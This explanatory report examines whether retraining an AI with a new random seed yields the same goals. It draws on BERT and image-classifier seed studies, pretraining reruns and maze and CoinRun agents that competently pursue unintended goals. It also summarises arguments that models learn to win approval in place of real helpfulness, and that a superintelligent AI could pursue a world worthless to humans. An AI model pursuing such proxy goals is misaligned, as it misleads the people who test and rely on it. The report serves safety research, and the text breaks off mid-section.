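# Whether retraining an AI would give it the same goals: evidence from classifiers and games

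## The question and the two comparisons

Developers train modern AI systems with an automatic procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system does well at its practice tasks. If a developer repeats the procedure with the same method and data, changing only the random elements, the second system will have different numbers but will usually score about the same on ordinary tests. Whether the two systems would also want the same things, in a sense of "want" that needs careful definition, is an open question in AI safety. This matters because developers test one trained model at length and then train its replacement, and the old test results apply to the replacement only to the extent that the new training run produces the same goals.

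Two well-studied kinds of system suggest opposite answers. Classifiers, which sort images or texts into categories, can score equally after separate training runs but treat unfamiliar inputs differently. Chess and Go programs play in much the same way even when different groups trained them separately.

### What happens in a training run

A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, and it produces one trained model. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that the weights start out random and that, after each answer, the procedure adjusts each one slightly according to whether it made the correct output more or less likely. After billions of repetitions, the outputs are good. The usual method for these adjustments is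 stochastic gradient descent.

Chance affects training at several points, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. A program generates both from a number called the random seed. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, notes that deep networks can give different results under the same overall settings, and that some of the causes are deliberate and others accidental. A rerun is a new training run with the same procedure and a different seed. A retrained successor is any later model from the same developer. It may be a plain rerun, but more often it also has new data, new rewards or a larger size. If even reruns end up with different goals, nobody should expect a successor with many other changes to have the same goals by default.

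Many systems also learn by reinforcement. The system acts, the training procedure scores the result, and actions that led to high scores become more likely. This score, called the reward, shapes the weights, but the trained system may end up pursuing something else.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a small game that shows the gap. An agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are valuable. When they then let it play for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples. The first 25 steps are in distribution for this agent, meaning that they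 resemble what it met in training. A grid without monsters is out of distribution, meaning that it differs from training in a way that affects which action is best. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had met grids without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

"Goal" here means the outcome a system competently brings about across varied situations, with no claim about inner experience. Shah and colleagues use a similar test: behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the network contains any representation of the goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use "want" in much the same way. According to *Book Review*, a post on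 the forum LessWrong, they find it easiest to say that the chess engine Stockfish "wants" to win. Under this behavioural definition, several goals can fit the same behaviour. During its first 25 steps, for example, the shield-collecting agent's goal might have been to collect shields always, or only while monsters were near.

### When training leaves the choice open

Machine-learning researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data. Suppose a set of photographs shows grass in every picture of a cow and in no other picture. A classifier that responds to the animal's shape and one that responds to the grass will both score perfectly on these photographs, but the second will miss a cow on a beach.

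A network whose weights have the values θ computes a function f(θ). Shah and colleagues point out that misgeneralization becomes possible when two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, give functions that both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which setting a developer gets depends on random effects, such as the starting weights, and on the network's inductive bias, which is the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data equally well. For example, a learner that draws a straight line through three points in a row, when infinitely many curves also pass through them, has a bias towards straight lines. Retraining keeps the inductive bias but redraws the random effects, so whether it reproduces a particular property depends largely on which of these two influences is stronger for that property.

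When the property is a goal, the failure is called goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing, out of distribution, a goal that fitted the training data but that nobody intended. In the main example that Shah and colleagues give, an agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training an expert partner shows the way. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, steering well around obstacles but losing points at sphere after sphere, although it could observe the losses. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. The definition excludes this second failure because the agent lost its ability to navigate, whereas the agent following the anti-expert kept that ability and used it to pursue the wrong goal.

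Path dependence is the sensitivity of the final model to the details of how training went. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*, describe the two extremes. With maximum path dependence, the outcome turns on which circuits (working parts of the network that do a particular job) form early, and these vary from run to run. With minimum path dependence, the order of learning makes no difference: better circuits displace the early ones, and separate runs end up in the same place. A commenter under their post supplied a toy case. A small network trained in the ordinary way drew one boundary between two groups of points. With a penalty on large weights for roughly the first 100 steps and none afterwards, it drew another, which was still there after at least 5,000 steps. The early treatment had ended long before and its effect had not. (This was a change of procedure,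 though, and not of seed.)

Hebbar and Hubinger list variance across runs as a separate property to measure, and they ask whether a more capable model's goal would vary with the random seed. They also ask whether reruns would scatter along a spectrum or fall into a few distinct clusters. If they fell into clusters, a developer who had trained several models might have seen most of what the training procedure can produce.

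Their post also suggests a trade-off between predicting a finished model by inspecting the same run halfway through and predicting it from a different run that has already finished. The first method should work better when path dependence is high, since early features persist, and the second should work better when it is low. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether the trade-off is real, and they stay mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth. Robert Kirk objected in the comments that the answer probably differs between training processes, and Hubinger agreed. That seems right, so no single experiment can settle the question for AI in general.

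### The case from classifiers and the case from games

The classifier comparison starts from the fact that two training runs with the same architecture, dataset and test score may still have learned different rules, because training never included cases where those rules gave different answers. Goals seem open to the same problem. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an AI might pursue something other than its training target, using the example of an AI that learned to paint a barn red. It might have ended up preferring smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks, and they think a mixture of such preferences is most likely. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted red, but they would lead to very different behaviour if the AI became much more capable. If the random seed can affect whether a classifier learns to detect grass or cows,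 it might also affect whether an agent comes to prefer colour or approval.

The argument from games is that competition pushes strong programs toward similar play. The rules of chess fix what counts as winning, and a strong opponent exploits any weak habit. A program that improves for long enough loses its bad habits, and with them many of the ways it could differ from other strong programs. Separate teams with separate code therefore arrive at similar play. If capable AI systems in general face problems that have a best approach, the random seed should matter less as they improve. But chess programs are all given the same objective, and it is disputed whether goals converge as strategies do.

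### Chaotic or regular?

Yudkowsky and Soares favor the view that retraining an AI could give it different goals. In the book's fourth chapter, they write that a powerful AI's preferences "might be chaotic enough" for a second attempt at training it to turn out differently from the first. They take this possibility seriously, but the sentence reports no experiment.

Their second reason for expecting divergence concerns what happens after training. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, also on the book's website, they argue that an AI able to rewrite itself would use its current preferences to choose its later ones, so subtle differences at the start could lead to vastly different endpoints. They compare this to people they know who trace their adult philosophy to a particular thought on a particular day around age six, and who doubt that the same thought would have come,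 or mattered as much, a few days later. Comparing reruns of present models cannot test this part of the claim, because two models might match closely at the end of training and drift apart afterwards.

The essayist Zack M. Davis shares the book's alarm about superintelligence but rejects this step in the reasoning. He argues that training does not choose evenly among the very many possible AIs that would pass it, so simply counting them does not show that nobody can know which one will come out. Gradient descent favours simple functions, and a great many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function. Davis contrasts a "regular" world, where the AI a developer gets depends on architecture and training data according to principles that people can study in advance, with a "chaotic" one, where the result depends heavily on the exact path that training took. He thinks deep learning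 is strikingly regular, and he cites experiments that compare the insides of separately trained networks. He adds that if the outcome of training were truly unpredictable, it would be hard to explain why today's methods of making chatbots behave well work at all.

Some of the evidence that sounds like support for chaos is about a network's weights rather than its answers. *The Butterfly Effect*, by Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues, starts from the observation that training may not reach the same solution each time, even when it succeeds. It cites earlier findings that noise in the first phase of training can send the same network to "disconnected minima", low-error settings of the weights separated by a barrier of higher error. Two networks separated in this way can still give the same answers to nearly every input, which is the possibility Davis relies on.

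Davis is right that counting candidates proves little without an account of how training chooses among them. His critics answer that a bias towards simplicity may still leave several simple functions possible. Kirk raised another difficulty in his exchange with Hubinger. A researcher can show that two runs differ by finding one input where they disagree, but to show that they are equivalent she would need to establish that they agree on practically all inputs, including the rare ones where two goals call for different actions. General evidence of regularity therefore makes shared goals more plausible without establishing them.

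### Agreement among runs and agreement with intent

In this report, convergence means that separate training runs agree on a behaviour, strategy or goal, whether or not the developer intended it. Whether the runs match what the developer intended is a separate question, though the two are easily confused.

The probability that two reruns share a goal can differ widely from the probability that one run has the intended goal. If a training procedure produces various goals with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, two independent reruns share a goal with probability p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …, while a single run has the intended goal with that goal's own probability. If the procedure produces one unintended goal 90% of the time and the intended one 10% of the time, two reruns agree in 82% of cases (0.81 + 0.01), nearly always on the unintended goal. If it instead produces the intended goal half the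 time and otherwise one of fifty unintended goals, each with a probability of 1%, the intended goal appears far more often, yet two reruns agree only about a quarter of the time. Reruns of a procedure that almost always produces the intended goal will usually agree, but agreement alone doesn't show that the shared goal is the intended one.

The high-agreement case has a plausible real counterpart. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the training data for chatbots fit two targets equally well: doing what is really helpful, and doing what makes people say the chatbot was helpful. They hold that present models are learning the second, as theorists had long predicted. They don't report how often this happens when training is repeated. But if they are right, this unintended result occurs regularly enough for people to have predicted it, which fits Davis's picture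 of training better than a chaotic one.

Their larger argument does not depend on chaos. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, restates it in three steps: current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, the world such AIs most want is one that humans would find worthless, and superintelligent ones would be in a position to get it. Carlsmith doubts the first step, but all three could hold even if every run produced the same strange drives. Davis does not infer safety from regularity. He thinks the hard part is knowing which training data would imply the behaviour people want, and a developer who chose the wrong data could get the same wrong result on every attempt.

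The two questions also call for different experiments. A researcher can test whether runs agree by training several models and comparing them on unfamiliar inputs, without knowing what goal the developer intended. Testing whether a model has the intended goal can be done with a single model, but it requires a clear statement of that goal and a situation in which rival goals would lead to different behavior. The anti-expert provides such a situation, and it exposed an unintended goal in the agent that Shah and colleagues tested. That result doesn't establish whether a rerun of the agent would also have followed its partner.

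## Text and image classifiers: equal test scores, different rules

The evidence from classifiers comes from experiments in which researchers trained the same model many times and tested every copy on unfamiliar inputs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports the best known of these experiments, which used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

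### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

Google had pretrained BERT on a large body of general text. McCoy and colleagues then fine-tuned it 100 times, training it further on examples of a single task called natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis ("entailment"), contradicts it or leaves it open. The examples came from MNLI, a standard collection. In one, the premise is "Finally she turned back to him", the hypothesis is "She turned to him", and the label is entailment.

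The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small output layer, which turns BERT's internal state into one of the three answers. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and repeated only the last stage of training. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the models would differ more if each run also repeated the pretraining.

On 9,815 MNLI items kept out of training, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of models gave the same label on an average of 93.1% of items. If their errors were unrelated, two models that are each right 84% of the time would agree on at most about 73% of items (0.84² where both are right, plus no more than 0.16² where they share a wrong answer). All 100 models got the same 6,526 items right and the same 526 wrong.

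A second test, HANS, contains items designed to catch shortcuts. In one, the premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctor". The premise doesn't imply the hypothesis. A model that answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise gets this item wrong, while a model that works out who did what to whom gets it right. MNLI has few items on which these two rules disagree, so a model can do well in training with either.

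On items with subject and object swapped in this way, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Guessing would give 50%. On items where a phrase such as "behind the manager" separates the subject from its verb, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. A model that always followed the word-overlap rule would score 0% on these items, and one that always followed the syntactic rule would score 100%. The typical model had therefore learned a mix of the two rules that relied more on word overlap, though the extent varied with the seed.

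The models were reasonably consistent on five of the six broad categories in HANS, so the wide spread came from the sixth. Even there, scores on passive sentences barely varied. When the premise said that the senators were helped by the managers, nearly every model accepted that the senators had helped the managers, and the best of the 100 models was right on only 4% of such items. The runs agreed on a wrong answer, as in the high-agreement case described earlier. A developer with a single fine-tuned BERT could have found its weaknesses on both passives and other sentences in the sixth category, but could not have known that a rerun would probably repeat the errors on passives and might well change the results on the other sentences.

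McCoy and colleagues suggested that many solutions have low error and nothing in training favors one over another, so small chance differences between runs determine which one a model learns. They proposed two remedies, models with stronger inductive biases and training data that cover more kinds of sentence. An earlier experiment gave some support to the first. McCoy and other collaborators had trained 100 copies of each of six kinds of network on data that fitted two rules. For some kinds of network, every copy learned the same rule, while for others, some copies learned one rule and some learned the other.

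### Photographs and pretraining seeds

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern in a range of systems and popularized the term "underspecification" for it. They trained many models that differed only in the random seed and compared them on stress tests, which are test sets with the inputs changed in one chosen way.

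For photographs, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. The copies averaged about 76% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of more than two points. The researchers also tested 30 copies of a larger classifier that had first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. These copies were far more accurate on the pixelated pictures, but their accuracy still varied more on those than on clean ones. Both groups varied far less than the BERT models did on swapped sentences. Pixelation makes every picture harder to classify, whereas the HANS items are designed so that two particular rules give different answers, which makes them more likely to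 expose a difference between runs.

In another experiment, the same team pretrained BERT from scratch five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, giving 100 models for each task. One stress test measured reliance on gender stereotypes, for example whether a model rated a sentence about a nurse as closer in meaning to the same sentence about a woman than to the same sentence about a man. The models differed in how strongly they relied on stereotypes, and the pretraining seed still had an effect after fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues held the pretrained weights fixed, so their experiment left out this source of variation.

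Image classifiers from different training runs can also differ on individual pictures, even when the pictures were not chosen to separate two rules. In *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks*, Fung, Murty and Rahnev (2025) trained networks from different starting weights to recognise objects, read digits and judge the tilt of striped patches. The copies reached similar overall accuracy, but the average correlation between their responses to individual new images ranged from 0.20 to 0.84 across measures such as correctness, confidence and response time. Some copies also had stable biases towards particular answers, as individual people do. This is weaker evidence for different rules than the BERT finding, because two classifiers can get different pictures wrong while using broadly the same rule.

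### Clusters with different shortcuts

The hundred BERT models that McCoy and colleagues published could have been spread evenly between the two rules or fallen into groups. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) sorted these models by a property of their weights.

Take two trained models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and build intermediate models along the straight line between them, with weights αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ for each α from 0 to 1. Let L stand for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The barrier between the two models is the largest value, along the line, of

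L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)].

Two models lie in the same low-error basin if the barrier between them is near zero, while a high barrier means that the models halfway between them perform worse than either. Juneja and colleagues used a slightly stricter version, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line, and sorted the models using only ordinary MNLI items, not HANS.

The models formed two clusters, with low barriers inside each and high barriers between them. On HANS items where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer, the 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% accuracy, against 30.1% for the larger cluster, although their MNLI averages were only half a point apart (83.9% and 84.4%). Neither group had learned the syntactic rule properly. The larger cluster was more prone to a different shortcut, which treats a sentence as implying every complete clause inside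 it. Under this shortcut, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies that the artist slept. The 12 models tended to avoid that mistake, apparently because they made so little use of sentence structure.

Extra training did not bring the clusters together. Juneja and colleagues tracked models during fine-tuning on a second task, recognising duplicate questions. They found that some models near the boundary drifted into the larger cluster, while those deep inside either cluster moved further in. This path dependence makes the rule partly predictable from early in the same run, as Hebbar and Hubinger suggested it would.

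The pattern was weaker on other tasks and under other training procedures. On the duplicate-question task, the clusters differed only slightly in their scores on reworded questions (0.436 and 0.424 out of 1). On a third task, judging whether English sentences are acceptable, 47 of 48 models fell into one cluster, and the one outlier did better than the rest on unfamiliar sentences. The clear clusters on MNLI also disappeared with either of two changes to the procedure, training the output layer alone before the whole network or starting from RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer. The RoBERTa models were much better at the word-overlap items, but the barriers between them were about as high as those between the BERT models. A barrier in the space of weights can therefore exist without a difference in rules, although the two occurred together in BERT.

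### What separately trained classifiers have in common

Despite these differences, a body of evidence suggests that separate runs learn much the same thing. Some of it comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers have known since 2013 that an example built to fool one network will often fool a separately trained network, even one with a different architecture.

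Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues explained this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that photographs contain fine patterns that people don't notice but that predict the correct label, and that separate networks learn many of the same patterns. To test this, they altered pictures so that a classifier mistook them for another category, then gave each picture the mistaken label. To a person, the new labels all looked wrong, with dogs marked as cats, for instance. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered photographs far better than chance, so the fine patterns it had learned were evidently real signs of those categories.

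This is directly relevant to how networks behave out of distribution. In an altered picture of a dog, the visible shape suggests one class and the fine pattern suggests another, which almost never happens in ordinary photographs. Separately trained networks tend to follow the pattern, which is not what their developers intended. However, alterations that fool one network don't always fool another, and attackers search for alterations that exploit a strong cue, so the finding gives little guidance about cases where two cues are equally strong.

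Nearly constant error on ordinary data along a path between two models does not show that every model on the path uses the same rule. Draxler and colleagues reported in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) that curved paths connect separately trained image classifiers, with almost constant error on both training and test data. This suggests that the separate solutions lie in one large connected region. Juneja and colleagues found a curved path between two BERT models, one of which relied heavily on word overlap and the other less so. Error on MNLI barely changed along the path, but error on HANS peaked in the middle, so many of the models generalized badly despite their similar MNLI scores.

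That check also supports Davis's point that training is not equally likely to reach every solution that fits the data. Many models in the low-error region rely on word overlap, yet 88 of the 100 runs ended in the better cluster.

A third line of evidence concerns how networks represent inputs internally. Two training runs usually assign quite different strings of numbers to the same photograph. Moschella and colleagues showed in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2022) that much of this difference is like a rotation of a map. They described each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, and these descriptions matched across runs closely enough to join the first half of one network to the second half of another with no further training. This is good evidence that runs organise familiar inputs alike, and it makes a shared rule more plausible.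 It does not show what the networks do when the inputs change, and a small difference in the geometry could matter a great deal in that case.

### More varied data, longer pretraining, larger models

BERT and ResNet-50 are small by present standards, and the results above are dated. Researchers have since asked whether better training removes the disagreement between models trained with different seeds. Much of this work uses language models that write out an answer instead of classifiers that choose a label, but the experiments have the same form.

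Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested the second remedy that McCoy and colleagues had proposed. They trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. Both rules give the same question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Every question in the training data fit both rules. The researchers varied the rest of the training text, which consisted of statements for the model to copy, and trained 50 models on each version, each with a different random seed.

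Every model was perfect on familiar sentences. When none of the statements to copy had a clause in the middle of another clause, as "who doesn't sing" is above, all 50 seeds failed to learn the English rule. When all the statements had such clauses, the seeds strongly favoured it. When the statements were mixed, some seeds favoured the English rule and others did not. With 5 to 20 distinct sentence structures the results were erratic, while with 50 or more the models reliably committed to one rule or the other. More variety increased agreement between runs, but the rule they agreed on depended on the content of the data. When 99% of the statements had no such clause, greater variety in the remaining 1% made the seeds converge on the wrong rule.

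Larger networks can follow a rule more consistently but differ more in which rule they follow. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used the same question task with 80 seeds for each model size. On the sentences that separate the rules, the three-layer networks' scores formed a single group around 70%, and few reached 100%, because most of these networks applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

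In the same work, a different kind of split disappeared in a larger model. The researchers took two models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, reset their last layers to random values 80 times, and trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. The 80 copies of the smaller model fell into two groups. One scored almost nothing because it never produced an answer in the right format, and the other scored at least 25%, the result expected from guessing. All copies of the larger model scored around 25% or higher. One outcome was better by the standard used in training, and the larger model reached it every time. Neither of the two grammar rules was better by that standard, and the extra capacity of larger models went into applying whichever rule they had happened to learn. Larger models should therefore agree more on goals if training favors one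 goal over others, as it did with answer formats, but size alone won't make them agree if training favors none, as with the grammar rules.

Larger model size helps more when agreement is measured on ordinary text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that separate training runs assign to each next word. The runs first converge during training and then diverge sharply. Larger models then slowly converge again, but smaller ones never do. Runs agree more on frequent words and grammatical function words than on rare words and content words, which models see less often in training.

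Even on standard benchmarks, how much scores vary between seeds depends on the test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained from eight different seeds on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. Accuracy varied greatly between seeds on many benchmarks, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed, while the models' general ability to predict text stayed relatively stable. For fine-tuning, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives variances over five seeds that correspond to a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and about 0.3 on the duplicate-question task. Scores on the second task likely vary less because it has more data or a simpler boundary between its answers. Both papers measure how well the models perform,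 so their results don't show whether the models would follow different rules on unfamiliar inputs.

McCoy and colleagues held pretraining fixed, and the RoBERTa result suggested that more pretraining might make runs agree. An experiment from November 2026 casts some doubt on that. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained a small language model 278 times on statements about the distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities. The model never saw the cities' coordinates and had to infer a map from these statements. They then fine-tuned every copy to compute the angle between two lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

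The 278 copies finished pretraining with losses within 5% of each other, and after fine-tuning the median copy answered 89% of the familiar kind of question correctly. On mixed questions, however, their accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed affected this accuracy much less than changing the pretraining seed, except for copies near the middle of the range. Low pretraining loss was also a poor predictor of accuracy on mixed questions. Only 15 of the 278 copies scored 30% or more, and just 2 of those were among the 27 with the lowest loss.

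Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal representations. When they trained a poor copy to imitate the internal representation of one of the best copies, its accuracy on mixed questions after fine-tuning rose from the floor to about 28%. When they trained it to imitate the good copy's outputs instead, its accuracy did not improve, even though the two models' predictions matched more closely than before. Two runs can therefore make nearly the same predictions on the training text and still differ in how well they learn a new task. This qualifies the finding of Moschella and colleagues, because representations that are similar enough for familiar inputs may not be similar enough for a new task.

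The cities are an artificial world, but Yang and Park repeated part of the work on two small models from Pythia, a family of public language models. Each model has ten public pretraining runs that differ only in the seed. Yang and Park taught the models separate facts about invented people and places, such as where a person lives and which country that city is in, then asked questions that required joining two facts. Across seeds, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for models with 160 million weights and from 30% to 54% for models with 410 million. The larger models did better and also differed more. Both sizes are much smaller than current commercial systems, and nobody has published a comparable set of pretraining reruns at commercial scale.

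Inspecting a pretrained model gave a weak indication of how it would turn out. Yang and Park applied a simple readout to each of the 278 copies before fine-tuning and ranked them by the result. The top tenth contained 7 of the 15 good copies, far more than expected by chance, but the other 8 ranked lower.

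## Maze agents: the same reward, different goals

Classifiers from separate training runs can differ only in the rules they use to assign labels, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning moves around and pursues things. Researchers can therefore put two candidate goals in different places and watch which one the agent heads for. The best-known experiments of this kind use small video games. In the first, agents from separate training runs pursued the same wrong goal.

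### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must get past obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) put the coin at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. After training on 100,000 of these levels, their agent played well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but mostly ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skill but used it to pursue a goal nobody intended.

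Counting coins can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many of them by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random among three rightward moves. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

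The agent might have been trying to reach the wall rather than to go right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going. The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to improve the agent's choice of actions. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall. A single training run had therefore produced two different wrong targets in the same system, going right for the part that chose actions and the wall for the critic.

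More varied training reduced the error. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin far more often, and higher percentages helped further. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out that the CoinRun experiment tried no percentage between zero and 2%. They tested smaller percentages in three similar games. In one, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. Under ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was about the same in a game with keys and chests, but 1% was enough in a game with cheese on a dish.

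A few informative levels, where the corner and the cheese call for different actions, may not be enough to produce the intended goal. Suppose the score on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels are informative. An agent that always goes to the corner still does as well as possible on all the other levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training tends to stop once the score is within some small margin ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, then training can stop at an agent with the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on the inductive bias. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that seek out the levels on which the agent falls furthest short and train on those more often. In the corner game, these methods produced the intended goal when only 1% of the levels were informative.

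Langosco and colleagues report that agents in each of their games behaved consistently across several random seeds, so a developer who retrained the CoinRun agent would probably have got another that ran past the coin.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Another of their games seemed to give the same kind of result. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and the researchers then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there. Training had never settled whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designer had wanted lines. The result held across seeds here too, which suggested that such networks generalize by colour.

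Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) looked at this case much more closely in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first ran the original code and found that the agent could not always see both objects. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line disappear about half of the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. Some of the agent's apparent preference for the gem may therefore have been an inability to see the line.

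They then built a simpler version of the game. Every maze was 5 × 5, with no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without stepping on the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking. One training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

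### One hundred seeds

For the main experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes, none of which had appeared in training, and took two measurements.

The researchers measured competence by counting the steps an agent needed to reach either object. A trained agent took about 4 on average, and one moving at random took about 96. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. Even an agent that pursues only one object won't score 100%, because it sometimes steps on the other along the way. When they tested an agent in a maze with a yellow line and an invisible object, it stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

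The researchers reproduced the original finding with a red line and a yellow gem. Most of the 100 agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, and most in both groups remained competent. The agents had already differed in the red-line test, but that test mostly didn't reveal it. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their competence.

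### How a colour channel becomes a goal

The explanation lies in how a picture reaches the network. It arrives as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. There is no grid for yellow. A pure yellow pixel has the value 255 in the red grid, 255 in the green grid and 0 in the blue one. On a black background, the objects therefore look like this to the agent:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
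|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | bright | bright | dark |
| Red line | bright | dark | dark |
| Green line | dark | bright | dark |
| Blue line | dark | dark | bright |

During training, the yellow line shows up equally well in the red grid and the green grid. An agent earns the same reward whichever grid it uses to find the line, so training doesn't favor either one. Chance differences between runs determine which grid an agent comes to depend on.

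In a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, an agent that depends on the green grid goes to the gem, the only bright object in that grid, and so appears to prefer colour. In a maze with a green line and a yellow gem, both objects are bright in the green grid. The same agent tends to choose the line, presumably because it has the shape the agent met in training, and so appears to prefer shape. An agent that depends on the red grid does the reverse, going to the red line in the first maze and avoiding the green line in the second. "Prefers colour" and "prefers shape" are therefore poor descriptions of both agents.

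Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this account by replacing the coloured textures behind the original mazes with plain black and training 100 new agents. The results for the red line and the green line now looked much more alike. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green one, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both grids.

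If the choice of grid determines what an agent seeks, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also be the ones that prefer a yellow gem to a red line. Across agents, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). The researchers called this reasonably strong but weaker than they had expected.

Some of the remaining variation has no good explanation yet. Agent-8894, named after its random seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned something about both shape and colour. The results from 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background were a more serious problem. A red line is visible in only one grid, so the researchers expected these agents to agree, but they split about evenly when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem. Both objects are bright in the red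 grid, so something other than the choice of grid must have differed between the runs.

### One agent in 512

A white line is bright in all three grids, so an agent has more ways to find it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, tested each one on 11 pairs of objects, and then searched the results for unusual agents.

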